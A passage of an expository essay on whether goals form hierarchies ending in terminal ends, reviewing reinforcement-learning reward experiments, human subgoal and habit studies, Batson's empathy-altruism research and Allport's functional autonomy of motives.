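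Their agents lived for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another, and these corners varied from one life to the next. After eating, an agent was free of hunger for one step. After a drink, thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at each step, and a thirsty agent could not eat. Fitness rose by one for every step on which the agent wasn't hungry. Drinking did not directly raise fitness, so by that standard water was purely a means to food.

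The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning one number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. Many did better than the best reward that depended on hunger alone, and all of these made thirst unpleasant in itself. The best function gave a hungry agent −0.01 if it wasn't thirsty and −0.05 if it was. Some other functions kept agents free of thirst for much longer, but those agents ended with lower fitness because avoiding thirst had become too rewarding. Presumably a moderate penalty helps because it gives the agent an immediate signal that being thirsty is bad, whereas an agent rewarded only for meals has to learn this from meals many steps later.

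If so, the advantage should shrink as the agent gets better at looking ahead. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) found that it does in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*. They built a simulated bird that hunts for worms in three dead-end corridors, and gave it an extra reward for doing things it hadn't done recently. When the bird could look ahead eight steps or more, it could always see how to reach the worm, and no extra reward could improve on a reward for eating. When it could not look ahead at all, it acted at random whatever its rewards were. In between, the extra reward helped a lot, in some cases as much as looking two steps further ahead.

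In their next test, the bird could see a worm only when both were on the same square. The best reward gave a weight of 0.989 to doing something new and 0.147 to eating. A bird with this reward ate about 0.07 worms per step, compared with 0.006 for a bird that moved at random and almost none for a bird rewarded only for eating.

Someone who knew the fitness rule would draw a goal graph with water as a means to food and exploration as a means to worms. In the agents' own goal graphs, avoiding thirst and doing something new are ends, as a child's welfare can be for a parent. Singh and colleagues think evolution probably made play and exploration enjoyable in this way. Their experiment does not show that only a lasting reward for the means would help, because the reward functions they searched did not include potentials, which might also have sped up learning.

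### What the models take for granted

Most of the hierarchy claim is built into these models. Termination holds because all value comes from reward, and under the Bellman equation a loop of pure means has no value. The reward function normally stays the same throughout the agent's life, so stability holds too. But the reward can depend on the agent's condition, so an agent with fixed ends may seek water one moment and food the next.

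The models also assume a common scale, because the reward is a single number. According to the reward hypothesis, everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of such a number. Murphy remarks that whether this is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". Mannion, Devlin and colleagues drop the assumption of a common scale in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, where an agent's reward is a list of numbers, one for each objective. If one policy is better for the first objective and another for the second, the list alone doesn't determine which to follow.

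An agent with a single reward number can have more than one terminal goal. The nurse's reward could be the sum of 10 for her daughter's schooling and 3 for understanding intensive care. Insisting that she wants both only for the reward would repeat the mistake of calling everything she wants "enjoyment".

The models leave derivation partly open, because the value of a means may lag behind the value of its end. Suppose the agent has learned the way through the doorway, can only go forward, and finds that the goal no longer pays. After each move, it replaces its estimate for the square it just left with one based on its current estimate for the next square. On the first trip it learns only that the last move is worthless. On the second trip the move before that loses its value, and so on back. The move into the doorway from outside keeps its full value of 7.29 until the fourth trip. The agent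 has no record of what the doorway was for, only a number for how good it is to go there. An agent that plans with a map of the building would mark the goal as empty after one visit and lose interest in the doorway at once.

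## Behavioural and brain experiments on subgoals

Programmers gave the agents in the previous section their subgoals, but watching where people go doesn't show whether they have subgoals. Someone who walks through a doorway may have aimed for the doorway first or only for the room beyond, and her path is the same either way. In tasks like those, a single rule without subgoals could produce every path that a set of options produces. Psychologists have therefore studied which part of a route people think of first, which of two equally short routes they take, and how their brains respond when a subgoal moves.

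### Where people divide a route

Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, had 40 people learn the layout of a small town to make deliveries there. The town had ten places, each with three neighbours. A single link joined its two halves, so every trip between the halves went through the two places at the ends of that link. Participants never saw a map, but spent at least 40 minutes picking out the neighbours of one place after another. Each participant then chose a site for a bus stop, which they could jump to from anywhere during the deliveries. After an adjustment for chance, participants chose the two linking places as their first choice 4.4 times as often as the other places.

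The participants had evidently noticed the bottleneck, but a bus stop there saves steps however a person plans. In the next two experiments, participants answered questions about routes in a town of 19 places with one bottleneck in the middle. Ten participants had to name any one place on the shortest route across town, and they tended to name the bottleneck. Another 21 answered questions such as whether a trip from A to B would go through C. They answered faster when C was the bottleneck, whether the correct answer was yes or no. This makes sense if they first worked out which side of the bottleneck A and B were on, then filled in the steps between.

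The last experiment used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move pieces between three posts and may put only certain pieces on top of others. Some of its problems have two equally short solutions. The possible arrangements of the pieces can be divided into three regions, according to which post holds the largest piece. One solution crosses between regions once, and the other crosses twice. Of 35 participants, 17 mostly took the solution with one crossing and seven mostly took the other.

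Solway and colleagues hold that the best subgoals let an agent find solutions to all its likely tasks in the fewest attempts on average. Poorly chosen subgoals can be worse than none. In a simulated building, an agent given ready-made routes to the corners of the rooms learned more slowly than one without them.

### Clusters that come from earlier trips

Tomov, Yagati and colleagues (2020), in *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning*, propose that people assume their surroundings fall into hidden clusters and infer these clusters from experience. On this account, people infer that places probably belong together if they have many connections between them, are the start and end of the same trip, or are neighbours that bring similar rewards. People then plan from cluster to cluster before they plan the steps within each one.

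Tomov and colleagues separated the effect of trips from the effect of bottlenecks by using a subway map without bottlenecks. Its stations, numbered here from 1 to 10, formed a ring. The 87 participants made 80 practice trips: 20 from station 1 to 3, 20 from 4 to 6, 20 from 10 to 7, and 20 between random stations. They then had to go from 6 to 1, which takes five stops in either direction. If the practice trips had produced the clusters 1–3, 4–6 and 7–10, the route through station 5 would cross one boundary and the route through station 7 would cross two. As the model predicted, 58 of the 87 set off towards station 5.

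The researchers then removed station 10, which made the route through station 5 one stop longer than the other. Of 78 people with the same kind of practice, 53 still took the longer route. People who had practised only on random trips took it significantly less often.

Participants had often travelled from station 5 to station 6, but an experiment with 127 people makes it unlikely that they had simply come to associate the two. In that experiment, the first round of practice was meant to produce clusters that favoured the route through station 7, although station 6 had appeared with 7 no more often than with 5. People gradually came to prefer that route, and their preference reversed when the practice trips changed.

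These results complicate the idea that subgoals derive from final ends. Participants who took the longer way were trying to reach station 1, but earlier trips made for other purposes influenced their choice of route. The detour added only one stop, and they might well have avoided it if it had added ten.

### Subgoals that save planning effort

In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (2023), Correa, Ho and colleagues argue that people choose subgoals that make planning easier. Someone going from work to the post office might first plan how to get to a café she knows, because the post office is easy to find from there. The model adds the number of steps in a plan to the time needed to find it. The best subgoals keep this total low, averaged over all the trips a person might make.

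A subgoal can reduce the number of routes a person has to consider. As a rough example, if every place has three exits, there are 3⁶ = 729 possible six-step routes, but someone who knows a good halfway point has to consider only 3³ = 27 routes for each half, or 54 in total. The benefit depends on how people search. If an agent moves at random until it reaches the goal, a subgoal usually makes the search longer, because the agent could have reached the goal without passing through the subgoal.

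Earlier experiments could not separate the three models well, since all of them predict that people will choose an obvious bottleneck. The models differ more when a single place connects two parts of unequal size. Correa and colleagues' model picks that place, whereas Tomov and colleagues' model divides the network by cutting the fewest connections, and the connecting place may not be on the boundary of that division. Correa and colleagues therefore used 30 eight-place networks drawn at random from a large set. Each of their 806 participants practised finding routes in one network and then answered questions about it, including which place they would set as a subgoal for each of ten trips. The scores below show how much better each model predicted these answers than random guessing would.

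| Model or rule | Which places make good subgoals | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tomov and colleagues | Those on the boundaries between densely connected clusters | 3,679 |
| Solway and colleagues | Those on the boundaries of regions whose routes are useful for many trips | 3,930 |
| Correa and colleagues | Those that most reduce the cost of searching and travelling | 5,183 |
| Betweenness centrality | Those that lie on the most shortest routes | 5,598 |

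The planning-cost model did best of the three, but betweenness centrality, a simple measure from network mathematics, did better still. Correa and colleagues suggest that people use something like it as a shortcut for finding the subgoals that save the most planning. People could also favour well-placed stops for some other reason, and the scores don't establish which explanation is right.

The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the other two models. Both divide a network into regions, so the researchers had to decide how to turn a region into a single subgoal. The practice trips were random, so they were unlikely to shape the clusters as trips had on the subway map.

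Most of this evidence is people's own reports of their subgoals, and the instructions had suggested that setting subgoals might help. When a trip had several equally short routes, 75.4% of the routes people had taken were consistent with the subgoal they later named, only slightly more than the 70.5% expected if they had picked among the shortest routes at random. The routes and the answers were recorded minutes apart, which may have weakened the connection between them.

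People may even accept more steps if the plan is simpler. In *Representational efficiency outweighs action efficiency in human program induction* (2018), Sanborn, Bourgin and colleagues asked 164 people without programming experience to write instructions for a robot that had to switch on lights. One puzzle could be solved in 46 actions. Someone who stored and reused repeated stretches of that solution could write it in 29 instructions, but another solution took only 22 instructions and 87 actions. Participants who could store stretches wrote shorter programs and made the robot take longer paths than those who could not, even when they got no bonus for short programs. However, the robot did the walking, while participants had to drag each instruction into place, so a short program saved them manual work as well as giving them a simpler plan.

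### Does reaching a subgoal act as a reward?

Ribas-Fernandes, Solway and colleagues (2011), in *A Neural Signature of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, looked for signs of pseudo-rewards in people. Participants used a joystick to drive a truck across a screen to a package and then on to a house. On some trials the package jumped to a new place before the truck reached it. The researchers chose a new place on the same ellipse as the old one, with the truck and the house at the foci, so the package could move closer to the truck or farther away without changing the total length of the journey.

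Suppose the package is four moves away and the house, by way of the package, is eight. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1 at each, the package has a value of 0.9³ = 0.73 and the house a value of 0.9⁷ = 0.48. The package then jumps to a place six moves away. The house is still eight moves away, so its value stays at 0.48, and an agent without subgoals would register no change. In an agent with a pseudo-reward for the package, the package's value would fall to 0.9⁵ = 0.59. This drop of 0.14 is a prediction error, the difference between what the agent expected and what it now expects.

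The researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalps of nine people. The voltage dipped when the package jumped farther away, compared with jumps that left its distance unchanged, so surprise alone doesn't explain the dip. A similar dip usually follows bad news about a reward. The researchers then scanned the brains of 30 other people. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, rose with the size of the predicted error. In a third group, of 14 people, activity increased in the right nucleus accumbens when the package jumped closer, but did not increase significantly in the left. The nucleus accumbens often responds to unexpectedly good outcomes. These samples are small, and the last result in particular needs repeating.

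Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues also tested another possible explanation, that participants simply liked picking up packages. They let 22 people choose which of two packages to deliver. If picking up a package were rewarding in itself, people should have preferred the one they could reach sooner. The length of the whole journey strongly affected their choices, but the distance to the package had no detectable effect. The package seems to have worked like a pseudo-reward in a computer model, guiding people towards it without adding to the value of the trip. This fits derivation, since people valued getting the package only as part of a delivery.

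An instruction alone can make a meaningless picture something like a reward. In *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2022) had people learn by trial and error which key to press for each image. In one condition, a correct answer earned points. In the other, it produced an abstract picture that participants had never seen and that the researchers had just told them to treat as the goal. People learned from these pictures too, and the pictures produced reward-like signals in some of the same brain circuits as points did. But in one part of the striatum, a region central to reward learning, the prediction errors for goal pictures were not statistically significant.

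Such signals do not show that someone wants a thing for its own sake. In most studies of choice, people are told to pick the option they like best, so the most rewarding option is also the one that fits their goal. In *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019) separated reward from fit with the goal by sometimes asking people to pick the worst option. Both choices and brain activity depended more on how well an option fitted the current goal than on how rewarding it was, though there were also separate signals of expected reward. A brain response to the package may therefore mean only that the person was trying to get it at that moment.

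### Routine action without stored goals

Participants in most of these experiments were working out something new, but much of daily life is routine. Psychologists disagree about whether people need stored goals for routine tasks. On the traditional view, which Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice turned into a computer model, someone making coffee activates a schema, a stored plan for the whole task. That schema activates smaller ones for steps such as adding sugar, each with its own goal.

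Botvinick and Plaut (2004), in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, built a neural network that had no units for schemas or goals. At each step the network received what was in view, what was in hand and its own internal state from the step before, and produced the next action. After training on examples of making coffee and tea, it could do both. When the researchers added noise to its internal state, it made slips like those of absent-minded people. With more noise, its actions became disorganised, like those of some patients with brain damage.

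If people's routines work like this, an observer could draw a goal graph of someone making coffee even though nothing in her mind corresponds to the graph's lower goals. She would add sugar because that is the next step. The nurse who goes to her course only because it is Tuesday would be an example on a larger scale.

Cooper and Shallice (2006) replied in *Hierarchical Schemas and Goals in the Control of Sequential Behavior* that a network of this sort can't explain how flexible routine action is. Someone who finds the sugar bowl empty can open a packet instead, because she knows that either would sweeten the coffee. She can also skip the step if a friend has already added sugar. A network that has learned only the order of actions has no separate record of what the sugar is for. More training could cover these cases, but people seem to manage substitutions they have never practised. This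 is a good reason to think that people can use goals when a routine breaks down, but a weaker reason to think that they do so when nothing goes wrong.

Later researchers combined the two approaches. Clay Holroyd and colleagues first compared a network without goal units to brain activity in people doing a simplified coffee-and-tea task, and found the closest match in the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC). They then added goal units, which made the network's internal states more alike within a goal and less alike between goals. Foinikianaki, Ikink and colleagues (2025), in *ACC representations of reward-driven motivation over hierarchically-organized behavior*, tested this kind of network against brain scans of 50 people. Participants prepared coffee with cream and water, or tea with sugar and water, and could add the two ingredients in either order, which gave four sequences of six steps. Half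 earned one euro for every correct coffee and nothing for tea, and the other half the reverse.

The researchers simulated payment by switching the goal unit for a sequence fully on, and no payment by leaving it off. With the unit on, the network made no mistakes, and with it off, about 80% of its actions were correct. People were also more accurate on the paid drink, but the difference was small (95% versus 92%). The researchers calculated how much the network's internal states differed between each pair of the 24 steps, and did the same for patterns of brain activity. The two sets of differences again matched best in the anterior cingulate cortex. Payment made the patterns there more distinct, mainly at the first step, when participants saw which drink to make.

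This doesn't settle the dispute, because the network without goal units had matched activity in the same region. Also, Botvinick and Plaut's argument was about things people have done hundreds of times, but the participants were following rules they had learned that day, and each trial began with a screen showing them what to make.

Li and McClelland (2022), in *A weighted constraint satisfaction approach to human goal-directed decision making*, question whether people separate a subgoal from the rest of a task even when they are planning. They first gave people a maze in which the best first step depended on the positions of the start and the goal. They then made this maze the first part of a larger one, so that the old goal became a subgoal on the way to a new one. The position of the new goal did not change which first step was best, but it still affected people's choices a little, and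 less so in people who chose more accurately. Li and McClelland conclude that people may attend mostly to the subgoal without ever separating it from what comes later. This is compatible with the hierarchy claim, which is about what people want things for and does not require them to think about one goal at a time.

### Keeping to a goal after a better one appears

Simulated agents usually did better when they could drop an option partway through, but people seem less ready to switch. In *Intention beyond desire* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), people moved through a grid towards either of two equally desirable destinations. After a player set off towards one, an unexpected drift sometimes left her closer to the other. A model that maximised expected reward would then switch, but people tended to keep going towards the destination they had first chosen.

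They also tended to commit early, avoiding the path that kept both destinations open and taking one that led towards a single destination. The researchers conclude that people form intentions, which settle what they will do and keep the rejected desire from interfering. They suggest that this may save mental effort and make people's actions easier for others to predict.

Both destinations had the same reward, so the reward can't explain why people still preferred the one they had chosen after it became farther away. The choice itself seems to have made it somewhat more attractive. A defender of derivation could answer that people also want to avoid the trouble of deciding again, and that keeping to the plan serves this second goal. To test this answer, a researcher could make switching effortless, for instance by marking the nearer destination on the screen, or make not switching so much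 worse that no saving in effort could justify it.

### Who supplied the final goal

In all of these experiments, the researchers told people what to aim for. Presumably few participants wanted to bring a package to a picture of a house for its own sake. Some worked for bonuses and others for course credit. Tomov and colleagues paid a fixed $3 for their first subway experiment, partly to encourage people to finish quickly. A participant may have gone to station 5 to reach station 1, reached station 1 to finish the experiment, and finished to get the money. The top goal in the researchers' diagram would then be an intermediate goal for her, and the experiment did not measure what she wanted the money for.

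These experiments give good evidence that people form instrumental goals under a goal they have accepted, but no evidence that chains of goals end in terminal goals. The results would look the same if a participant's chain ended in one terminal goal, in several, or in a habit of doing what researchers ask. The experiments also give little evidence about whether terminal goals are stable or share a common scale, since most sessions lasted about an hour or less and gave people one task at a time.

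These experiments bear more directly on derivation, but the evidence is mixed. People's choices between packages suggest that a subgoal has no value apart from its end, though Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues did not test whether people would keep collecting packages once deliveries were no longer rewarded. The subway detours and the loyalty to a first destination suggest that past tasks and past decisions also affect what people aim for.

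## Experiments that separate an end from its means

When a means and an end always occur together, behaviour alone can't show which of them someone wants. *Evidence for Altruism* (Batson and Shaw, 1991) illustrates the problem with two colleagues, Suzie and Frank. Suzie loves music, and one morning she is unusually attentive to Frank, who has money. She may like him, or she may hope he will take her to a concert. After lunch she finds her father has sent her two tickets. If she now ignores Frank and invites John, Frank can be fairly sure she wanted the concert.

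Frank can work this out because Suzie can now get to the concert without him. An experimenter can similarly offer the suspected end without the means, or make the end unappealing and see whether the subject still pursues the means. Both methods rely on derivation, the claim that a means stops motivating the subject when it no longer serves its end. Researchers who study rats are fairly sure that a hungry rat presses a lever to get food, so they can test derivation itself. Researchers who study helping assume derivation and use it to find out what the helper wants.

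### Spoiling the food

Psychologists use a test called outcome devaluation to find out whether an action becomes less attractive when its end loses value. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published the classic version in 1981. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of food pellet and received another kind regardless of what they did. The researchers then took away the lever and gave the rats one kind of pellet followed by an injection that made them ill, until they refused to eat that kind. For some rats this was the earned pellet, and for others it was the free one. Finally, the researchers put the lever back but disconnected it from the food. Rats that had turned against the earned pellets pressed less than rats that had turned against the free ones.

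All the rats had been ill and had come to dislike a food, so a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference. They had no lever to press while they were ill, so they couldn't have associated pressing with nausea. Pressing produced nothing in the final test, so they couldn't learn then that it led to something they now disliked. To press less, a rat had to combine what it knew about the lever with what it had since learned about the pellet.

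*Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* shows why the final test has to be run without food. Rats that had earlier received amphetamine learned to press a lever for a food that the researchers then paired with nausea. In the test without food, these rats pressed as much as rats that still liked the food, even though they visited the food tray less and so evidently no longer liked it. When pressing produced the food again, one group pressed less than rats that still liked it. From this test alone, a researcher might have concluded that this group had been pressing to get the food all along.

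Many researchers now use satiety instead of illness, since a rat that has eaten its fill of one food still wants others. In *Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the Expression of Incentive Motivation*, for example, rats had unlimited access to one kind of pellet for an hour before the test. *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* describes rats that had learned to press two levers for two different foods. During five minutes in which neither lever delivered food, the rats pressed less on the one that used to bring the food they had just eaten, whether or not they had received cocaine.

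The rats pressed the lever less once the food became less attractive, as we would expect if the lever's value derived from the food's. But Adams found in 1982 that long training can remove this effect. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after the pellets had made them ill, whereas rats that had earned 500 kept pressing. Psychologists call such an action a habit. It resembles the behaviour of the corridor agent, which stored a value for the doorway but no record of what the doorway was for.

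The amount of training may not have such a simple effect. Iguchi and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, trained groups of ten or eleven rats for 2, 8 or 16 days. Only the rats with 8 days of training pressed less when they were full of the food they had worked for. A rat that keeps pressing when it is full may therefore have had either too little training or too much.

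### Finding out that the food has lost its value

Bernard Balleine and Dickinson found another reason for persistence in 1991. They trained rats to press a lever for sugar in a single session, and then made them ill once. When the lever came back, the rats went on pressing it unless they had tasted the sugar again in the meantime. Similarly, Balleine then found that rats that had learned to press for food when well fed did not press harder when hungry until they had eaten that food while hungry.

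Balleine and Dickinson called this incentive learning. On their account, the animal acts on the value it has learned to give the food, and it may have to taste the food while in its new condition to revise that value. A rat that eats until it is full tastes the food as it becomes full. Repeated bouts of illness also give the rat this experience, because it tastes the food again on each later occasion.

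Someone might likewise set out for a restaurant whose soup made her ill last week and discover only at the first spoonful that she no longer wants it. She would still have made the trip for the soup. If a person keeps pursuing a means after its end has lost its value, that counts against the view that she wanted the means for the sake of the end only if she has registered the loss.

### Snacks and key presses

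In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported a human version of the overtraining experiment. Pictures on a screen showed which of two keys would earn M&Ms and which would earn Fritos, a corn snack. One group trained for one day and the other for three consecutive days. Participants then ate one of the snacks until they had had enough, and returned to the keys for a test in which pressing earned no food. The one-day group pressed less for the snack they were tired of, while the three-day group kept pressing for it.

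De Wit and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five failed attempts to produce habits through extra training, including attempts to repeat Tricomi's experiment. Two later groups also found that people with little training persisted about as much as people with a lot. They suggested that even brief training had made the habit as strong as it could get. If so, derivation fails in people very quickly.

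*The evaluation of devaluation* suggests instead that many participants still wanted the snack. Researchers can't force people to keep eating, and people may feel embarrassed about overeating or misunderstand the purpose of the task. Someone who still wants a few M&Ms has a good reason to press the key. The researchers registered their plan in advance, replaced the snacks with money, and again found that extra training made no difference.

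An experimenter can also change what an action does while leaving the reward as attractive as before. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports three preregistered experiments in which pressing a key first made a reward more likely and later made it less likely. After three days of training, people cut back their pressing just as much as people who had trained less. This supports derivation more clearly than the snack experiments do, because the result doesn't depend on whether participants were full. But three days is far less practice than people get with a habit such as locking the front door every day for twenty years, so the experiments provide little evidence about habits that old.

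### Helping Elaine

According to psychological egoism, everything people want for its own sake is some benefit to themselves. An egoist can accept that people want to relieve others' suffering, but must treat this desire as a means to some benefit of their own. Daniel Batson proposed that empathy for someone in need produces a desire for that person's welfare as an end in itself. By empathy he means feelings such as sympathy, compassion and tenderness.

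Batson tested the egoistic explanation that people help a sufferer only to end their own discomfort at watching. Leaving would also end that discomfort but wouldn't help the sufferer, so he varied how easy it was to leave. An easy exit should reduce helping among people who feel empathy if they want only to end their own discomfort, but should make little difference if they want the sufferer to be better off.

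In an experiment published by Batson and others in 1981, 44 women watched what they believed was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks. Elaine was an actor on a recording. She explained that a childhood accident had made her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the experimenter asked each participant whether she would take Elaine's place. Some participants knew that if they refused, they would have to watch eight more rounds, while others knew they could leave. To vary empathy, the researchers gave each participant a questionnaire, supposedly Elaine's, with answers either very like her own or very different. The table shows how many agreed to take the shocks.

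| | Free to leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different (low empathy) | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed similar (high empathy) | 91% | 82% |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on altruism, co-written by the philosophers Stephen Stich and John Doris, explains how such results bear on ultimate desires. If participants want Elaine's shocks to stop only because they believe this will end their own discomfort, they lose that reason to take the shocks once they believe that leaving will end it more easily. Most low-empathy participants behaved as if they had reasoned this way. The high-empathy participants did not, so their desire to help Elaine apparently didn't depend on a desire to feel better.

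The experiment had only eleven women in each group, so it was weak evidence on its own, but Batson and others found the same pattern with other people in need and other ways of making escape easy. The exception was an experiment in which participants expected shocks that were "clearly painful but not harmful". Even those who felt a lot of empathy helped less when they could leave. Batson had predicted this because a wish to avoid severe pain can outweigh a sincere wish to help. That is reasonable, since a terminal goal can be weak, but it also means that a failure to help could not have refuted his hypothesis.

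The reasoning about escape has a gap, because a participant who feels for Elaine may expect to keep thinking about her after leaving the building, and may help in order to avoid that. Stocks and others tested this in 2009 by varying how easily people expected to forget the sufferer. People who felt more empathy still helped more when they thought forgetting would be easy.

### Guilt, praise and sadness

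Egoists can also argue that people help to avoid feeling guilty, and that they would feel guiltier if they had felt sympathy. People can't easily escape their own guilt, so Batson and others gave them good excuses for not helping. In one experiment, participants received a form for offering help to a young woman. It showed that either five or only two of the seven people asked before them had agreed. Low-empathy participants helped less when most others had refused, but high-empathy participants helped at a high rate either way.

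In one experiment, volunteers had to pass a test before they could take over someone's electric shocks. The researchers told some participants that most students passed and others that most failed. Anyone who only wanted a clear conscience could volunteer for the hard test, make little effort and fail without blame. Low-empathy participants did worse on the test when they thought it was hard, whereas high-empathy participants did better. Batson and Shaw take this as a sign that the high-empathy group really wanted to qualify.

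To test whether people who feel empathy help for the sake of praise or pride, the researchers arranged for some sufferers to escape their shocks by chance. Anyone who wanted credit for helping should have been disappointed to lose the opportunity. But high-empathy participants reported about as much improvement in mood when the person escaped by chance as when they had helped the person escape.

Fear of other people's disapproval is easier to remove. Jim Fultz and others told participants about a lonely student called Janet and asked if they would spend time with her. Empathy went with more helping even when participants believed that nobody would know if they refused. But the two studies had only 22 and 32 participants, and a later attempt to repeat this line of work only partly succeeded. Researchers also usually try to produce empathy by asking people to imagine how the other person feels.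 This doesn't reliably produce more sympathy than giving no instruction, so some of the difference between groups probably comes from telling the low-empathy group to stay objective.

The argument about sadness is less settled. Robert Cialdini and others proposed that empathy makes people sad and that they help others in order to cheer themselves up. If so, people who expect something else to cheer them up shouldn't need to help. Mark Schaller and Cialdini reported this result in 1988 but admitted that the evidence was weak. Batson's group found in two experiments that high-empathy participants still helped when they expected their mood to improve anyway. Batson and Shaw conclude that the sadness explanation is probably wrong but acknowledge that they may be mistaken.

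### Is the other person part of the self?

Cialdini, Brown and colleagues (1997) raised a different objection in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship*. They argued that people who feel close to someone see part of themselves in that person, so when they help that person they are partly helping themselves. They asked students to think of a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a relative, and to imagine that this person had just been evicted. The students chose how much help they would give, from none to a rent-free home, and rated their sympathy. To describe the relationship, they also picked one of seven pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees, and rated how far they would use the word "we" for it. The researchers combined these two answers into a measure of "oneness".

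Sympathy no longer predicted helping once the researchers took oneness into account. Oneness alone explained 30% of the variation in how much help people offered, and sympathy alone explained less than 1%. The same pattern appeared in two further studies, one about helping orphaned children and the other about helping someone who needed to make a phone call.

Batson's group replied that the method was faulty, and found in two experiments of their own that empathy did affect helping. Cialdini's group answered in *Does empathy lead to anything more than superficial helping* that Batson's group had not properly measured the egoistic alternatives. Using new data and reanalyses of the old data, they argued that oneness explains helping that requires sacrifice, and that empathy produces superficial helping at best.

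A bigger problem for the objection is the meaning of "oneness". If participants literally believed that they and the other person were one individual, helping would be self-interested in the way that a 30-year-old woman's saving for her own old age is, and so consistent with egoism. But choosing a pair of overlapping circles hardly shows that they believed this. The philosopher Joshua May argues that the explanation fails on conceptual grounds, whatever the experiments find, and that someone who really believed she existed in two bodies would be deluded.

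If oneness is just closeness, it may well explain why people care about their friends, but that doesn't mean their own welfare is what they want. A woman who helps her sister because they are close can still want only that her sister has somewhere to live. These studies also didn't break the link between means and end. They measured feelings and asked what people would do, whereas Suzie's tickets gave her a real alternative. It is hard to see how anyone could test the literal version this way, since an experimenter can't benefit the self without the other if the two are the same person.

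### The explanations nobody has tested

Cialdini and colleagues made a fairer complaint about Batson's strategy of ruling out one egoistic motive at a time. A person might help to escape guilt in one experiment and sadness in another, so an experiment that excludes only one of these motives leaves the other possible. They recommend measuring several motives in the same situation. This is an improvement, but it still covers only the motives that researchers have thought of.

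The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a selfish motive that Batson's experiments did not rule out. Participants may have believed that God was watching and would punish them for refusing to help someone they felt sorry for. They would not have expected a sealed envelope to hide their decision from God, even if it hid it from the experimenter. Other possible motives are neither selfish nor altruistic, such as a terminal desire to follow the norms of one's culture, including a norm of helping people in distress.

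Batson defended his conclusion with Sherlock Holmes's rule that whatever is left after eliminating the impossible must be true. The rule works only if the list of possible explanations is complete. Suppose someone starts 50% confident that empathy produces a terminal desire to help, gives 8% to each of five egoistic explanations, and leaves 10% for explanations not on the list. If experiments rule out all five, her confidence rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%. Further experiments against the same five can't raise it more, because they don't test the unlisted explanations. She could become more confident by thinking of a new rival and ruling it out, but she could never be sure that she had thought of them all.

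Each test can show only that someone doesn't want a thing merely as a means to a particular other thing, such as relief from her own discomfort, so no finite series of such tests can prove that a goal is terminal. Stich, Doris and Preston-Roedder (2010), in *Altruism*, judge that the research has made illuminating progress without resolving the debate. That seems right, and the progress is considerable, since relief from discomfort was among the most popular egoistic explanations.

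Habit is a problem of a different sort, because it casts doubt on the assumption that a means loses its pull along with its end. Gęsiarz and Crockett suggested in 2015 that people sometimes help because others rewarded them for it in the past, even when they can expect no reward now. Such a helper would resemble Adams's overtrained rats. She would go on helping after an experimenter had removed every possible benefit to her, and the experimenter would wrongly infer that she wanted the other person's welfare for its own sake. (A motive that had outlived its first purpose and become an end would also pass the test, but in that case the inference would be correct.)

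The method supports firmer conclusions when people abandon the means. Among participants who felt little empathy for Elaine, the share who took her place fell from 64% to 18% when they were free to leave. Many of them, then, helped Elaine so that they wouldn't have to watch her, although the experiment can't show why they wanted to avoid watching.

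## Motives that outlast their original purpose

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), the American psychologist Gordon Allport argued that people often go on wanting something they first wanted as a means, even after it has stopped serving its original end. For example, a man may come to love the sea while earning his living as a sailor. If he later becomes a wealthy banker, he no longer needs a sailor's wages, but he may still long for the sea as much as before, or even more.

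### Allport's case

Allport argued against psychologists who traced every adult motive to a few innate ones. William McDougall held that the same parental instinct produced a mother's care for her children, an old philanthropist's kindness and a collector's enthusiasm for bric-a-brac. Freud and his followers traced many interests to the sexual instinct. Allport objected that the lists of basic motives didn't agree, and that none could explain why individuals want such different things. In his view, adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them, as a tree no longer depends on its seed.

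Most of his examples come from everyday life. A craftsman can't bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when careful work costs him money. A student takes a course because it meets at a convenient hour, and the subject absorbs her for life. A mother at first looks after an unwanted child only because she fears the neighbours' criticism or hopes for support in old age, but comes to love him. Years later he is a criminal who drains her savings, and the neighbours criticise her for indulging him, but she still supports him. This last example is especially good because her original motives would now count against helping him.

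Allport also collected experiments. Rats that had learned a habit while hungry often performed it when they were full. Factory workers who had sped up for a bonus kept up the pace after the bonus ended. Willard Olson twice put collodion, a solution that dries to a film, on rats' ears, which made the rats clean them. A month after he began, a microscope showed no remaining irritation, but the rats still made many more cleaning movements than untreated rats.

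These experiments show that behavior persisted, but not that it was permanent. Allport acknowledged that Olson's experiment left open whether the habit lasted. He also described rats that kept to a long path after learning a shorter one, but only "for a time".

In 1961 Allport distinguished two kinds of functional autonomy. Perseverative autonomy covers routines, rhythms and addictions that keep themselves going. Propriate autonomy, named after the "proprium", his term for the central part of the self, covers interests and values that belong to a person's sense of who she is. Tarabay and Teunisse (2020) quote a definition from the same year, which counts an acquired motive as autonomous if its tensions differ in kind from those it developed from. The student's interest could meet this definition while she still needed the course credit, so evidence that an interest is new in kind doesn't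 show that it would survive without its original purpose.

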